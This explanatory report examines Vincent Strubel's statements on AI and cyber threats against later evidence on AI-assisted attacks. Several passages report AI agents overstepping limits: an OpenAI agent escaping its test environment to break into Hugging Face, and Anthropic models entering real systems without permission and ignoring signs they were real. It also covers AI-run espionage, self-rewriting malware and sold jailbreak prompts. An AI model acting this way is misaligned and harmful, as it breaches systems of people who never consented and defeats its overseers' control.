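# Vincent Strubel on AI and cyber threats

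## Who is Vincent Strubel, and when has he spoken about AI?

Vincent Strubel is a French engineer and civil servant who has headed ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, since January 2023. ANSSI is a defensive body under the SGDSN, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. It protects the state's computer systems, helps the operators of critical services protect theirs, and responds when attacks succeed. Strubel treats artificial intelligence as one factor among several in the cyber threat. He holds that AI speeds up attacks people could already carry out, and that AI systems deployed in haste are themselves a weakness.

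### Career and office

The Council of Ministers appointed Strubel to lead ANSSI on 4 January 2023, according to the agency's press release (ANSSI, 2023). He took over the next day from Guillaume Poupard, who had held the post for nine years. A graduate of the École Polytechnique and Télécom ParisTech, Strubel joined ANSSI's predecessor in 2005 as a specialist in operating system security. He later ran a laboratory for hardware and software architectures, then the scientific and technical division, and from 2014 the whole Expertise department. In July 2020 he left to head OSIIC, a new service that operates the government's classified information systems. The official biography on ANSSI's *Leadership team* page gives the same sequence. Neither document lists a post in AI, and Strubel comes to the subject as a specialist in securing conventional systems.

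Strubel told the defence committee of the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, on 13 May 2026 that France has offensive cyber capabilities, but that they do not belong to ANSSI. He argued that this separation keeps roles clear and preserves trust in the agency (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). A year earlier, he had told the foreign affairs committee that ANSSI is not an intelligence or investigative service either (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 56*, 2025). Its analysts identify what they call an attack *modus operandi*, the set of techniques and procedures characteristic of one group, but it is up to the courts or political leaders to name the people or state behind it. This probably also limits what the agency can say about AI, since traces on a victim's network may not show whether a person or a language model wrote the attacker's code.

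ANSSI is small for its task. Strubel put its staff at about 660 in May 2026, compared with 634 in its activity report for 2023 and fewer than some of its European counterparts have. It can carry out about fifty security audits a year, while the state and some 300 "operators of vital importance" run thousands of systems. ANSSI therefore audits the most critical ones and, since 2014, has also qualified private firms to audit others. Deputies pressed Strubel on the results after attackers broke into a portal of ANTS, the agency responsible for French identity documents, in April 2026. He replied that ANSSI had audited and secured the file holding biometric data, and that the portal was not the most critical of the ANTS systems, although the attack did affect personal data.

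He also had to explain the new authority for digital affairs and AI that the prime minister had announced on 30 April 2026. A press article on the morning of the hearing described serious tension between the prime minister and ANSSI, which Strubel denied. He said the new authority would manage the state's information technology, while ANSSI would continue to set security requirements and check that ministries meet them.

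### The threat as he described it to deputies

Strubel divides attackers into states, criminals and hacktivists. States spy, as they have since computing began, but now more intensively. Criminals want money. Around 2020 they became organised in an almost industrial way, and he says nobody has been out of their reach since. Hacktivists, who attack in the name of a cause, want to build a reputation and to shock. The groups are becoming harder to tell apart because they share tools, skills circulate among them, and criminals and states sometimes work together. He had given the foreign affairs committee the same classification in May 2025, using the example of organised crime, which tends to operate from Russia, where it seems to enjoy a degree of impunity.

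ANSSI handled about 1,360 incidents in 2024 and about the same number in 2025. Strubel calls this a high plateau ("plateau haut"), not an explosion. On a typical day the agency receives about ten reports and confirms about four of them as incidents. The work each incident takes varies greatly. The largest response, to a case of state espionage, took 2,500 person-days or, as he put it, twenty people working full time for six months.

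Data theft grew by about 50% between 2024 and 2025. Strubel attributes the rise mostly to criminals' business incentives. Stealing data is simpler than running a ransomware attack (locking up a victim's files and demanding payment), harder to counter, and still profitable. Lone attackers, some of them very young, have also joined in for money and recognition. Many claims of data theft are false. Strubel said 60% of the cases ANSSI handled in 2025 were bluffs, and checking each claim takes effort whether or not it is true. Despite its visibility, data theft makes up only about 15% of the agency's caseload.

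Strubel warned the deputies that ANSSI's data carry selection biases and that there is no common unit for counting cyberattacks. ANSSI counted about 500 for the 2024 Paris Olympics, while the International Olympic Committee counted 55 billion. ANSSI counts an attack only if it has a target, an attacker and an effect that the attacker sought and obtained, while other counts include every message sent during an attempt to flood a website. For the same reason, he did not accept a deputy's suggestion that France is among the most attacked countries in the world, saying that nobody knows.

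The plateau covers only 2024 and 2025. It followed a rise from 2023, when ANSSI recorded 1,112 incidents, about a fifth fewer than in either of the next two years. 2026 has also been rough. Clapaud (2026), in *UECC 2026*, reported in September that ANSSI had called the summer "horrible". In November, Boero (2026), in *Après le piratage du fisc et des frigos*, described several large attacks that year. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu responded with a plan that imposes a minimum cybersecurity budget on each ministry.

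None of the figures Strubel gave in May separates attacks made with AI from the rest, and he did not mention AI when explaining the rise in data theft. He mentioned it only when discussing the future, as the first of two reasons to expect the situation to worsen. The second was the central scenario of France's 2025 strategic review, in which states, criminals and hacktivists attack at the same time, some targeting critical infrastructure and others paralysing hospitals and local authorities. His claim that AI will bring many more incidents is therefore a forecast, which the incident count up to 2025 neither supports nor refutes.

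### Three questions under one heading

"AI and cybersecurity" covers several problems, and the agency has a standard way of dividing them. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a page on its website, sets out three categories:

- **Attacks that use AI.** Attackers can automate their work, tailor it to each victim and vary it, which makes defence harder. ANSSI's name for this is cybersecurity "in the face of AI".
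- **Defence that uses AI.** The same technology can make security tools more effective and automate some of their functions. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, which repeats the division in the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *AI and Cybersecurity*, singles out the detection of attacks.
- **The security of AI systems.** An AI system has vulnerabilities like any other information system, and some that are specific to AI, so that existing security doctrine needs adapting.

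The agency says it wants AI to benefit defenders more than attackers. Most of the guidance listed on the page concerns the last category, including titles on securing generative AI systems, inventories of the software components in AI, and design principles for systems built around language models. Strubel's emphasis was different in May 2026, when he began with attackers, went on to the weaknesses of AI systems, and did not mention using AI for defence.

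### The record of his statements

The table lists public occasions from 2023 to 2026 when Strubel spoke or signed a text, including several that were not about AI. It leaves out publications that carry only the agency's name.

| Date | Occasion | Form of the record | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2023 | Hearing, National Assembly defence committee | Official transcript | Military programming bill for 2024 to 2030 |
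| January 2024 | Talk at the École Polytechnique | News report by the school | Scale of cybercrime; training and research |
| 7 May 2025 | Hearing, National Assembly foreign affairs committee | Official transcript | Mainly the Russian threat; no AI in the opening statement |
| 8 October 2025 | Opening of the Assises de la cybersécurité, Monaco | News release by the host government | Opening address |
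| 2026, before 13 May | Hearing, parliamentary inquiry committee | A deputy's later account | Dependence on foreign software |
| 13 May 2026 | Hearing, National Assembly defence committee | Official transcript | Hybrid threats; two paragraphs on AI |
| 2026 | Foreword to ANSSI's activity report for 2025 | Signed text | Strategy and technological risks |
| 28 June 2026 | Interview with the news site Clubic | Published interview | Encryption, NIS2, US export limits on Anthropic |
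| October 2026 | Assises de la cybersécurité, Monaco | Press report, by way of a machine-written summary | AI as a force multiplier |

The transcript of 13 May 2026 is the best evidence of what Strubel thinks about AI, because it is official and addresses the subject directly. In two short paragraphs of an opening statement about six pages long, he said that AI accelerates existing trends and that its mass deployment could create weaknesses of its own. The deputies did not ask him about either point and asked instead about ANTS, audits, sabotage and the delay in writing NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, into French law.

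A year earlier, in May 2025, Strubel had not mentioned AI in his opening statement. This may reflect the occasion rather than a later change of mind. France had just publicly attributed several cyberattacks to Russian military intelligence, for the first time on its own, and the committee had come to hear about Russia. His agency was already working on AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, ANSSI (2025) had presented its conclusions, including that systems containing AI are still software and share the vulnerabilities of ordinary software. That is the agency's position, and the hearing does not show how much weight Strubel himself gave it.

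Strubel's earlier appearances were about other subjects. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 57* (2023) records a hearing on military spending plans, where he appeared with Stéphane Bouillon, the head of the SGDSN. École Polytechnique's *Cybersecurity needs explode as cyberthreats grow* (2024) reports a talk about the changing scale of cybercrime and the specialists needed to respond to it.

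The May transcript contains a second-hand account of the 2026 inquiry-committee hearing. In it, the deputy Patricia Lemoine recalled that Strubel had warned the inquiry about the lack of any map of the software in use and about reliance on foreign publishers for security updates. Both problems bear on AI indirectly, since most organisations would be adding AI models to systems whose contents they already struggle to list. But Lemoine did not mention AI in her summary, so it would be wrong to count the hearing as a statement on AI.

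Strubel ends his foreword to ANSSI's 2025 activity report (2026) on a similar theme, writing that technological ruptures oblige the agency to rethink how it works. He lists the risks as multiplying vulnerabilities, loss of access to technology, foreign laws that apply across borders, and growing complexity. AI could plausibly contribute to the first and last, but he does not name it in the passage.

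The June interview dealt more closely with current events in AI. Clubic's *Chiffrement vs Police* (2026) introduces it as a conversation about several sensitive matters, including US restrictions on exports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. That topic concerns technological dependence more than attacks. The headline is about encryption, and the introduction also mentions questions on NIS2, the ANTS leak and the move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

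Strubel's appearances at the Assises, an annual gathering of the French cybersecurity industry in Monaco, are less well documented. The Government of Monaco's *25th Assises de la Cybersécurité opens in Monaco* (2025) names him among the speakers at the opening on 8 October 2025, and the Assises programme describes him as an architect of national digital resilience. Both are event notices, so they give no basis for attributing a view on AI to him.

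At the 2026 edition, which Les Assises de la cybersécurité (2026) scheduled for 7 to 10 October, Strubel said that AI is a force multiplier but will not make impossible attacks possible. The wording comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les agents IA bouleversent la cybersécurité, défensive et offensive* (2026), in which AI agents summarised an article from the French technology publication Next. The site published the summary without prior human review. The quotation fits what he told deputies in May, which is a reason to trust its gist, though not every word. In December, Le Fil IA's *Le dirigeant de Glimps juge que l'IA rend les cyberattaques quasi certaines* (2026) summarised an interview in which a security company executive restated the remark more loosely. This version is poor evidence of what Strubel said, because it is a machine's summary of another person's paraphrase.

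ANSSI's latest statement on AI is an institutional notice dated 4 December 2026. Anthropic had just published AI-generated results on the mathematics behind some of the new quantum-resistant encryption standards. ANSSI judged that the results had no immediate practical effect because the attack they describe would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations. By comparison, the universe contains an estimated 2^256 electrons. ANSSI still advised organisations to continue replacing their older cryptography and to finish moving all sensitive systems by the end of 2030.

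## How does he think AI helps attackers?

Strubel told the defence committee on 13 May 2026 that AI accelerates existing trends and is not "a total break". It helps attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or equipment that let them in, so attacks come faster and in greater numbers. He therefore expects significantly more incidents in the coming years, though he did not say how many.

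More attacks would not necessarily mean more incidents, because ANSSI counts an incident only when an attack succeeds. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Strubel said that most attacks fail, particularly on the systems the agency monitors, where it sees dozens of attempts every day. When a deputy asked what share succeeds overall, he replied that nobody can measure it. His forecast of more incidents therefore assumes that defences will not improve as quickly as attacks multiply.

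He had said much the same a year earlier, when two members of the foreign affairs committee asked him about AI on 7 May 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, he answered that AI certainly makes attacks easier but is not a fundamental change, because it removes no major obstacle to them. He did not expect a "cyberarmageddon". He said AI would make fake messages more convincing, but that badly written ones already persuade some people to click. He added that attackers were already automating their work and operating on a large scale before AI.

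His main example changed from deception in the 2025 hearing to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in the 2026 hearing. The later claim is more serious because phishing already works without AI, while relatively few attackers have the skill to find new flaws. Strubel did not explain the change, but one possible reason is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had just attracted wide attention. Campus Cyber (2026), a French cybersecurity hub, wrote that month that after Mythos nobody would have the right to be surprised. It added that attacks attributed to AI had until then been a marginal share of recorded incidents.

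### What AI saves at each step

The most detailed French account of how attackers use AI is ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, a twelve-page review dated 4 February 2026. It covers generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code. The review is the agency's assessment, not a statement by Strubel. Most of its cases come from companies such as Google and Microsoft, and ANSSI describes many of them as things attackers reportedly did.

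Finding a flaw takes expertise and patience, because someone has to read code or probe a system until it does something its makers did not intend. A tool that did this reliably would reduce the skill and time attackers need. In February, ANSSI judged most generative AI systems, including those on criminal forums, too unstable and too limited to find zero-day vulnerabilities quickly and in quantity. A zero-day is a flaw that is still unpublished or unpatched when attackers use it. At the time, there was no proven case of attackers exploiting a zero-day that an AI model had discovered.

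Defenders had got further than attackers in using AI to find flaws. In November 2024 the AI system Big Sleep showed that it could find them in source code. In June 2025 XBOW, which former GitHub engineers built to scan thousands of web applications at once, submitted hundreds of vulnerabilities, some of them critical, to bug bounty programmes. ANSSI acknowledged that attackers might benefit from similar advances, and that it is hard to judge their progress from their attacks alone. The absence of proven cases was therefore weak evidence, even in February, that attackers had not made such progress, and ANSSI's assessment predates Mythos.

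Once attackers know of a flaw, they need an exploit, the code or method for using it in an attack. ANSSI cited tests in which researchers tried about fifty generative AI systems. Only three helped to produce a working exploit, and that took many hours and several other resources. AI was more useful for writing malware, the malicious programs that attackers run on a victim's machine. In 2024 the group known as TA547 reportedly used a script written by a language model to break into a German company. Promptflux, a program that Google identified, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour so that security software does not recognise it. Researchers in New York built PromptLock, a ransomware prototype that uses a model to write the scripts for stealing and encrypting data during the attack. AI probably reduces the programming time such malware takes more than the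 expertise it requires, since ANSSI thought its developers were fairly sophisticated.

The evidence is stronger that AI helps attackers choose and deceive targets. It saves them time and money, and they no longer need to know foreign languages. Attackers linked to Iran reportedly used Gemini to research experts and organisations that interested them. Charcoal Typhoon, a group linked to China, reportedly used AI to write phishing messages in 2024. North Korea's Lazarus group reportedly used it to create fake companies and employees on social networks. Criminals can buy deepfakes, which are faked or altered recordings of a person, for a few tens of dollars.

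ANSSI's own analysts had also repeatedly found websites that seemed to be AI-generated, which attackers used to host malware or collect technical data on visitors. According to the agency's annual review, *Cyber Threat Overview 2025*, the sites were recognizable by unrelated text in the middle of paragraphs. Such carelessness fits Strubel's remark that deception does not have to be good to work.

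AI also lets attackers of all kinds act faster, and therefore against more targets, according to ANSSI. They can use it after a break-in too. Ukraine's cyber defence department said in February 2025 that Russian operators had used AI to search large volumes of stolen data for anything of interest, which would otherwise take analysts a long time.

A more recent case combines several of these steps. Artex is a tool that uses AI agents to test network security. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026), published on 26 November, Microsoft found that several state-linked and criminal groups were using it to map networks, attack passwords and other credentials, and look for vulnerabilities. In some intrusions they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Attackers also reportedly used Artex against the European Commission. The case fits Strubel's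 description because none of these tasks is new, but it also suggests that attackers have advanced since ANSSI's February review.

Others at the Assises in October 2026 agreed with Strubel about the speed. According to Le Fil IA's machine-written summary, Bertrand Le Piolot, head of cybersecurity at the lottery operator FDJ United, said attack methods using generative AI had become faster and more autonomous, though they were not new. It also reports that General Patrick Touak, head of the interior ministry's cyber command, was astonished at how quickly AI had multiplied attacks. The summary gives no figures for either claim.

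ANSSI said in February that it had identified no AI system able to carry out every stage of an attack alone, and that it knew of no cyberattack on a French organisation made with AI. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the AI-generated websites its analysts had found, unless the attackers were targeting organisations elsewhere or the agency does not count preparing a website as an attack. ANSSI nevertheless thought that experienced groups might fully or almost fully automate an attack in the short to medium term. It considered it plausible that AI would raise both the level and the number of attacks, especially against poorly secured systems. This goes slightly further than Strubel did in May, when he spoke of volume and speed.

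### How quickly do attackers exploit new flaws?

Strubel told the deputies that the world could reach 50,000 identified vulnerabilities in a year, and that attackers exploit about 30% of them within 24 hours of publication. He used these figures to argue that nobody can fix every flaw immediately, so organisations need systems that can tolerate some flaws for a time. He was not discussing AI at that moment.

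Taken literally, his figure means that attackers exploit 15,000 vulnerabilities a year almost as soon as they become public. This is almost certainly a slip, either by Strubel or in the transcript. Later in the hearing, the deputy Antoine Valentin cited ANSSI's report for a similar percentage, but only of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025. He said that 29% of these had been exploited by the day they were published. This matches the *Cyber Threat Overview*, which takes the figure from a January 2026 study by the security company VulnCheck. The same page of the overview says that attackers exploit only 6% of all vulnerabilities.

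Six per cent of 50,000 is 3,000 exploited vulnerabilities, and 29% of those is 870, less than 2% of the total. Strubel's wording applies the 29% to all 50,000, which gives a number about 17 times as large. The 870 is a rough estimate, because the two percentages come from different studies. The time limits also differ, since ANSSI's figure includes flaws that attackers were already using before publication. Strubel's practical conclusion still holds, because even 870 a year is more than two a day, and some of them will have no patch when the attacks begin.

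A percentage for a single year cannot show that attackers are getting faster, or that AI is the reason. According to ANSSI, the number of published vulnerabilities has grown by an average of 18% a year since 2020, so this growth began before generative AI tools were in wide use. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has better evidence of acceleration. *L'IA fait changer d'échelle les menaces cyber* (Saillofest, 2026) reported in October that the IMF found the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers had used by the day of disclosure rose from just over 50% in 2025 to more than 70% in 2026. The IMF attributed the rise partly to AI.

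The IMF's 2026 figure relies on partial data, and its 2025 figure is far above VulnCheck's 29% for what looks like the same measure. The two organisations probably track different sets of flaws, so the gap between VulnCheck's 29% and the IMF's 70% is not evidence that the share more than doubled in a year. The rise in the IMF's own figures supports Strubel's claim that attacks are speeding up, but it does not show how much AI contributed.

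### The skill barrier

Strubel has said less about whether AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks that were previously beyond them. His closest remark, on 7 May 2025, was that AI removes no major obstacle but makes attacks easier. He was speaking of attackers in general, although the deputy had asked about states, organised crime and activists. His comment in October 2026 that AI will not make impossible attacks possible does not settle the question. If a beginner can now carry out an attack that only an expert team could manage a few years ago, the attack is not of a new kind, but far more people can attempt it. Strubel could therefore be right about which attacks are possible and still underestimate how many people will be able to carry them out.

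In May 2026, Strubel described lone attackers, some of whom he said police had arrested at 15. He spoke of a criminal world that was reorganising after a series of arrests, and did not link the lone attackers to AI. He added that the flaws behind data thefts are often basic and that attackers have exploited them for years. Some small hydroelectric installations were open to the internet and still had the default password "1-1-1-1", so getting into them took little skill, with or without AI.

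In February 2026, ANSSI said that generative AI can be a good way for less experienced attackers to learn and can make them more productive, for example by answering technical questions. Experienced groups use it more like a ready-made attack toolkit such as Cobalt Strike. It helps them produce text in several languages, research targets faster and write code that is harder to trace to them. The agency's examples of AI-driven malware appear to be the work of skilled developers, and it did not say that AI turns beginners into experts.

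Beginners can, however, buy some of what they lack. Since 2023, criminals have sold chatbots without safety restrictions, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, for around a hundred dollars a month. In 2024 others began selling prompts that get around the restrictions on ordinary models. ANSSI found that the unrestricted chatbots vary in quality, so their existence is evidence of demand for such help but little evidence of how well it works.

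The skill barrier can also fall without AI. In the *Cyber Threat Overview*, ANSSI explains that the more people know about a vulnerability, the less skill they need to exploit it. Attackers can compare software before and after a security update, or follow published technical details. In summer 2025, ANSSI saw attackers exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software from the end of June, before any patch existed. After 21 July, when people began publishing sample exploits, many more attackers could exploit the flaws. AI could shorten this delay by helping attackers write an exploit before anyone publishes one. This would be an acceleration in Strubel's sense and would also lower the skill barrier.

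### More intrusions without new techniques

A force multiplier can greatly increase the number of successful attacks even if attackers learn nothing new. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 1,000 attempts and 2% succeed. AI then lets them make three times as many attempts, because each one takes less work. It also doubles their success rate, because their messages are more convincing and they exploit flaws before these are patched. Successful attacks rise from 20 to 120.

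| Illustration (invented numbers) | Attempts | Success rate | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Three times the attempts | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Twice the success rate | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Both | 3,000 | 4% | 120 |

Intrusions rise sixfold, although every one uses a method that already existed. If defenders held the success rate at 2%, there would still be 60 intrusions. To get back to 20, they would have to cut the rate to about 0.7%, a third of the original rate. Strubel told the deputies that defending, analysing and repairing are always harder and more expensive than attacking, which is a reason to doubt that defenders could do this quickly.

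## Does he think AI can attack on its own, and does the evidence bear him out?

At the Assises in October 2026, Strubel said that AI complicates ANSSI's task and is a force multiplier, but that it "will not make impossible attacks possible". Le Fil IA's machine-written summary presents this as the consensus among the speakers. A month earlier, in Journal du Net's *Maria Iacono et Fabrice Bru (Les Assises de la cybersécurité)* (2026), the organisers had urged the profession to analyse the upheavals of AI "without extremism".

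The remark is about what attacks can achieve, so an AI system that broke into a company alone, using methods that skilled people already use, would not contradict it. Strubel had addressed autonomous attacks separately in April, when he said that AI could not yet run a whole attack by itself. Tests later in the year have made that claim harder to defend.

### What he said under oath

Strubel made his most direct statement on autonomous attacks on 30 April 2026, when he testified to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, asked whether ANSSI had been able to evaluate Claude Mythos. Strubel replied that the agency had no access to the model. He said that, like most observers, it was relying on indirect accounts, which called for some caution.

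He added that AI was getting better at finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, but that this did not mean a model like Mythos could today conduct an entire cyberattack on its own. The model could give a human attacker credible material for both tasks. People still had to run the complete attack, which means understanding the victim's infrastructure and linking one action to the next.

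Strubel was describing the state of the technology in April, not a permanent limit. He called Mythos a milestone on an existing path rather than a break, and said that other developers were already reaching comparable levels and that the next models would go further. ANSSI (2026) had taken a similar position in February, reporting that it had not itself identified a system capable of every stage of an attack. Strubel did not return to the question of autonomy when he spoke to the defence committee on 13 May.

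In these hearings, Strubel did not dismiss the alarm about AI as hype. The closest he came was to tell the inquiry that he was looking beyond Anthropic's own account of Mythos. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, France's advisory council on AI, was blunter, writing in its April note on the model that AI attracts a great deal of hype and "announcement-driven marketing". Both had reason to be wary of a company's description of its own product, but Strubel's doubts were not based on testing it.

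### Impossible for whom?

Strubel could mean "impossible" for anyone, or only for a given attacker who lacks the expertise, staff or money. If AI lowers the skill barrier, his remark holds only in the first sense.

His April testimony fits the claim that AI will not make the impossible possible, if "impossible" means impossible for anyone. He told the inquiry that a model can help a human attacker both find a flaw and exploit it. Some attackers could do neither without help, so AI makes possible an attack that was impossible for them. The phrase "force multiplier" slightly supports the other reading, impossible for a particular attacker, because multiplying no skill gives nothing. His 2025 remark that AI removes no major obstacle also slightly supports it. Still, "impossible for anyone" is the more likely meaning, because only that reading is consistent with what he had said five months before.

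Baba Aissa (2026), in *Si une bande de gamins peut faire ça*, reported on 26 October that Cathedral, an American start-up, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours. Anthropic disputed how serious the intrusion was. The headline quotes a remark that if "a bunch of kids" can do this, the Chinese may not be far behind. But Cathedral is a security company, so the case is better evidence that AI lets a small group of specialists work quickly than that it turns beginners into capable attackers.

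A stronger version of Strubel's remark has also circulated. According to Le Fil IA, an executive at Glimps, which sells tools for detecting attacks, cited Strubel in December as observing that AI does not make new attacks possible, but makes those that often failed succeed almost every time. The claim about success rates does not appear in the October quotation. The executive may have added it, or the machine that summarised the interview may have combined two people's views. ZDNet published the interview in the advertising section of its site, which is another reason for caution.

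The addition also fits badly with Strubel's statement in May, in the Assemblée nationale transcript, that most attacks fail. ANSSI sees dozens of attempts each day. Even at only 24 a day, that would be 8,760 a year, and if nearly all succeeded, they would produce more than six times the 1,366 incidents ANSSI recorded in 2025. Something could have changed between May and October, but he would hardly have called a change that large a mere complication.

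### Mythos and the French reaction

Anthropic presented Mythos in April 2026 as too powerful to release freely. Lemoine noted in a parliamentary question to the government, *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, that the company had limited access to about forty organisations, almost all of them American. Latombe told Strubel that the head of the US Federal Reserve had summoned bankers and told them to use the model against a risk the authorities considered real. French officials therefore faced a question of dependence as well as security, because they had to judge the threat from a model they could neither examine nor use for their own defence.

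Campus Cyber was more alarmed than Strubel. It wrote in May that AI models were close to outperforming human experts in cybersecurity, and that their spread from the laboratory to the market created a systemic risk for all cyberdefence. It expected the change to be profound and irreversible, though it also warned against giving in to anxiety about Mythos. A speaker on the armed forces' cyber defence used similar language before the defence committee. The Assemblée nationale transcript of that session lists AI with the quantum computer among "technologies de rupture", whereas Strubel had declined to call Mythos a "rupture". Security practitioners, by contrast, told Reuters that fears about Mythos were overstated.

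Strubel and Campus Cyber disagree less than their wording suggests. Campus Cyber bases its warning on the expectation that other developers will match Mythos and later models will surpass it, and Strubel expected the same. They differ on whether a steady acceleration can end in a break. Campus Cyber thinks it can, because defenders everywhere would face the same capable tools at once. Strubel answered that one should reason over the medium term and not around a single event.

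The results of Anthropic's programme that uses Mythos to find flaws give some support to both. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Bilan après 5 mois*, reported in September that the model had identified 26,000 flaws in five months, but that developers had repaired less than 1% of them. Strubel cites 50,000 vulnerabilities a year worldwide, or about 21,000 in five months, so this one programme reported more flaws than the whole world usually publishes in that time.

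The comparison is rough, because a flaw that a model reports is not necessarily one that an attacker can use. The repair rate is the more troubling number. Strubel had said in April that most organisations could not apply patches in time even without AI adding to the flow, so finding flaws faster does little for them until someone can fix them faster too. (He also told the inquiry that attackers exploit a third of the 50,000 on the day of publication. He made almost the same mistake in May, so it was probably his own and not the transcriber's.)

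### Who was in charge of the intrusions?

The best-known case of AI-run espionage predates Strubel's testimony. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about thirty organisations worldwide. Foissey, in *Agents IA*, a note on Microsoft's site, describes how the attackers automated reconnaissance, the exploitation of flaws and the theft of data. Foissey calls this the use of autonomous agents "end to end", but also writes that AI performed most of the technical actions, which is a weaker claim.

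Anthropic's own account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), put the AI's share of the work at 80 to 90%. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had found. The attack was not autonomous, since people directed it. But the AI was already doing much of the work of linking one action to the next in September 2025, about seven months before Strubel spoke, which weakens the idea that this was a human task.

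The unintended intrusions of summer 2026 are a closer test. In July, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week after that news came out, Baba Aissa reported in *Nous y voilà* (2026) that Anthropic had found three cases of its models entering real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task.

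The incidents show that an AI system can get into a real organisation without anyone steering it, which is a large part, though not all, of what Strubel said in April only humans could do. However, people had set those models a hacking exercise, and the reports do not establish that the models could have completed a full campaign of theft or sabotage against a target that was looking for them.

In the French article *Le scénario catastrophe d'une IA qui pirate un pays entier* (Boero, 2026), published on 30 October, six experts assessed how far an AI agent could already go alone. The article treats the Hugging Face intrusion as the point at which the question stopped being theoretical. Its headline includes the claim "technically, nothing prevents it", referring to an AI hacking a whole country. That claim describes what the technology allows but gives no probability, and most such attempts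 could still fail.

The AI companies had already gone further than Strubel. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA estiment que les cyberdéfenses actuelles ne tiendront bientôt*, reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and 126 other organisations had signed an open letter warning that current defences would not withstand AI-driven attacks for much longer and asking companies and governments to mobilise at once. Some signatories sell the models or the defences, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. But they also know more than ANSSI did in April about what unreleased models can do, and a company does not obviously gain by advertising the danger of its own product.

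### The UK institute's simulated network

The strongest evidence against Strubel's April statement came in December. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested two OpenAI models against the hardest simulated company network it had built, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, less than two months' subscription to one of the criminal chatbots sold since 2023.

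Progress had been quick. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on this network, and only in April, the month Strubel testified, had Mythos Preview become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended one. His statement was therefore already questionable for easy targets when he made it, and by December it no longer held for a difficult one, at least in a laboratory. Getting through such a network requires a model to work out how the systems fit together and to choose each step based on the last, the two abilities he had said remained human.

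The conditions favoured the attacker in three ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse at least some of the work. An error in the setup gave the models more initial access than the designers had planned. No defenders were watching the network or trying to remove the intruder.

The lack of defenders in the British test's simulated network matters most for France. Strubel's claim that most attacks fail is strongest for the systems that ANSSI supervises, where someone can notice an intrusion and respond. The British result does not show that an AI system could remain undetected there, or recover after being blocked. It applies more directly to the many organisations that have nobody monitoring their systems at night, or at all. A small local authority may resemble the simulated network in this respect, and its systems are probably less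 well hardened.

Attackers also need access to a capable model without safeguards, though this limit may be temporary. In April, the selected organisations could use Mythos but a French security agency could not, so the average criminal presumably could not either. Strubel expected other developers to catch up, which implies that this barrier will fall. The price of $168 a run would then stop very few people.

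None of this refutes the October remark if "impossible" means impossible for anyone, because skilled teams were breaking into hardened company networks long before AI could. The result is much stronger evidence against the idea that AI cannot extend what a given attacker can do, since the person who starts such a run may need to understand very little of it.

### Cryptography, the hardest case

Cryptography is different because some attacks on it are infeasible for everyone. A well-designed scheme protects data by requiring an attacker to do more computation than any organisation could manage. If an AI system finds a mathematical shortcut, the computation required can fall far enough to make the attack feasible. Without that shortcut, even the most skilled people could not have carried out the attack.

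In July 2026, Mythos Preview found such a shortcut for attacking HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

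Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes roughly 2^128 operations, which nobody can perform. At 64 bits it takes about 2^64, which a well-funded organisation can manage. These numbers illustrate the principle and are not measurements of the work needed to attack HAWK.

No organisation was using HAWK, so the discovery gave attackers nothing to break into. *Claude Mythos Preview aurait trouvé deux failles cryptographiques inédites* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that the model had also found a weakness in a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Both results were theoretical and did not affect systems in use. Strubel's defenders could add that human cryptographers also break candidate schemes, which is the purpose of public review, but the model found the HAWK attack in less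 than three days after experts had missed it for two years.

ANSSI's opinion of 4 December is reassuring about the present risk from Anthropic's later cryptographic results, which concern mathematical structures called lattices. ANSSI found that, at the settings the US standards use, the new attack needs much more computation than the best attacks researchers already knew. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened confidence in FrodoKEM, a scheme built on lattices with less internal structure. But ANSSI considered the attack method new and thought that others might build on it.

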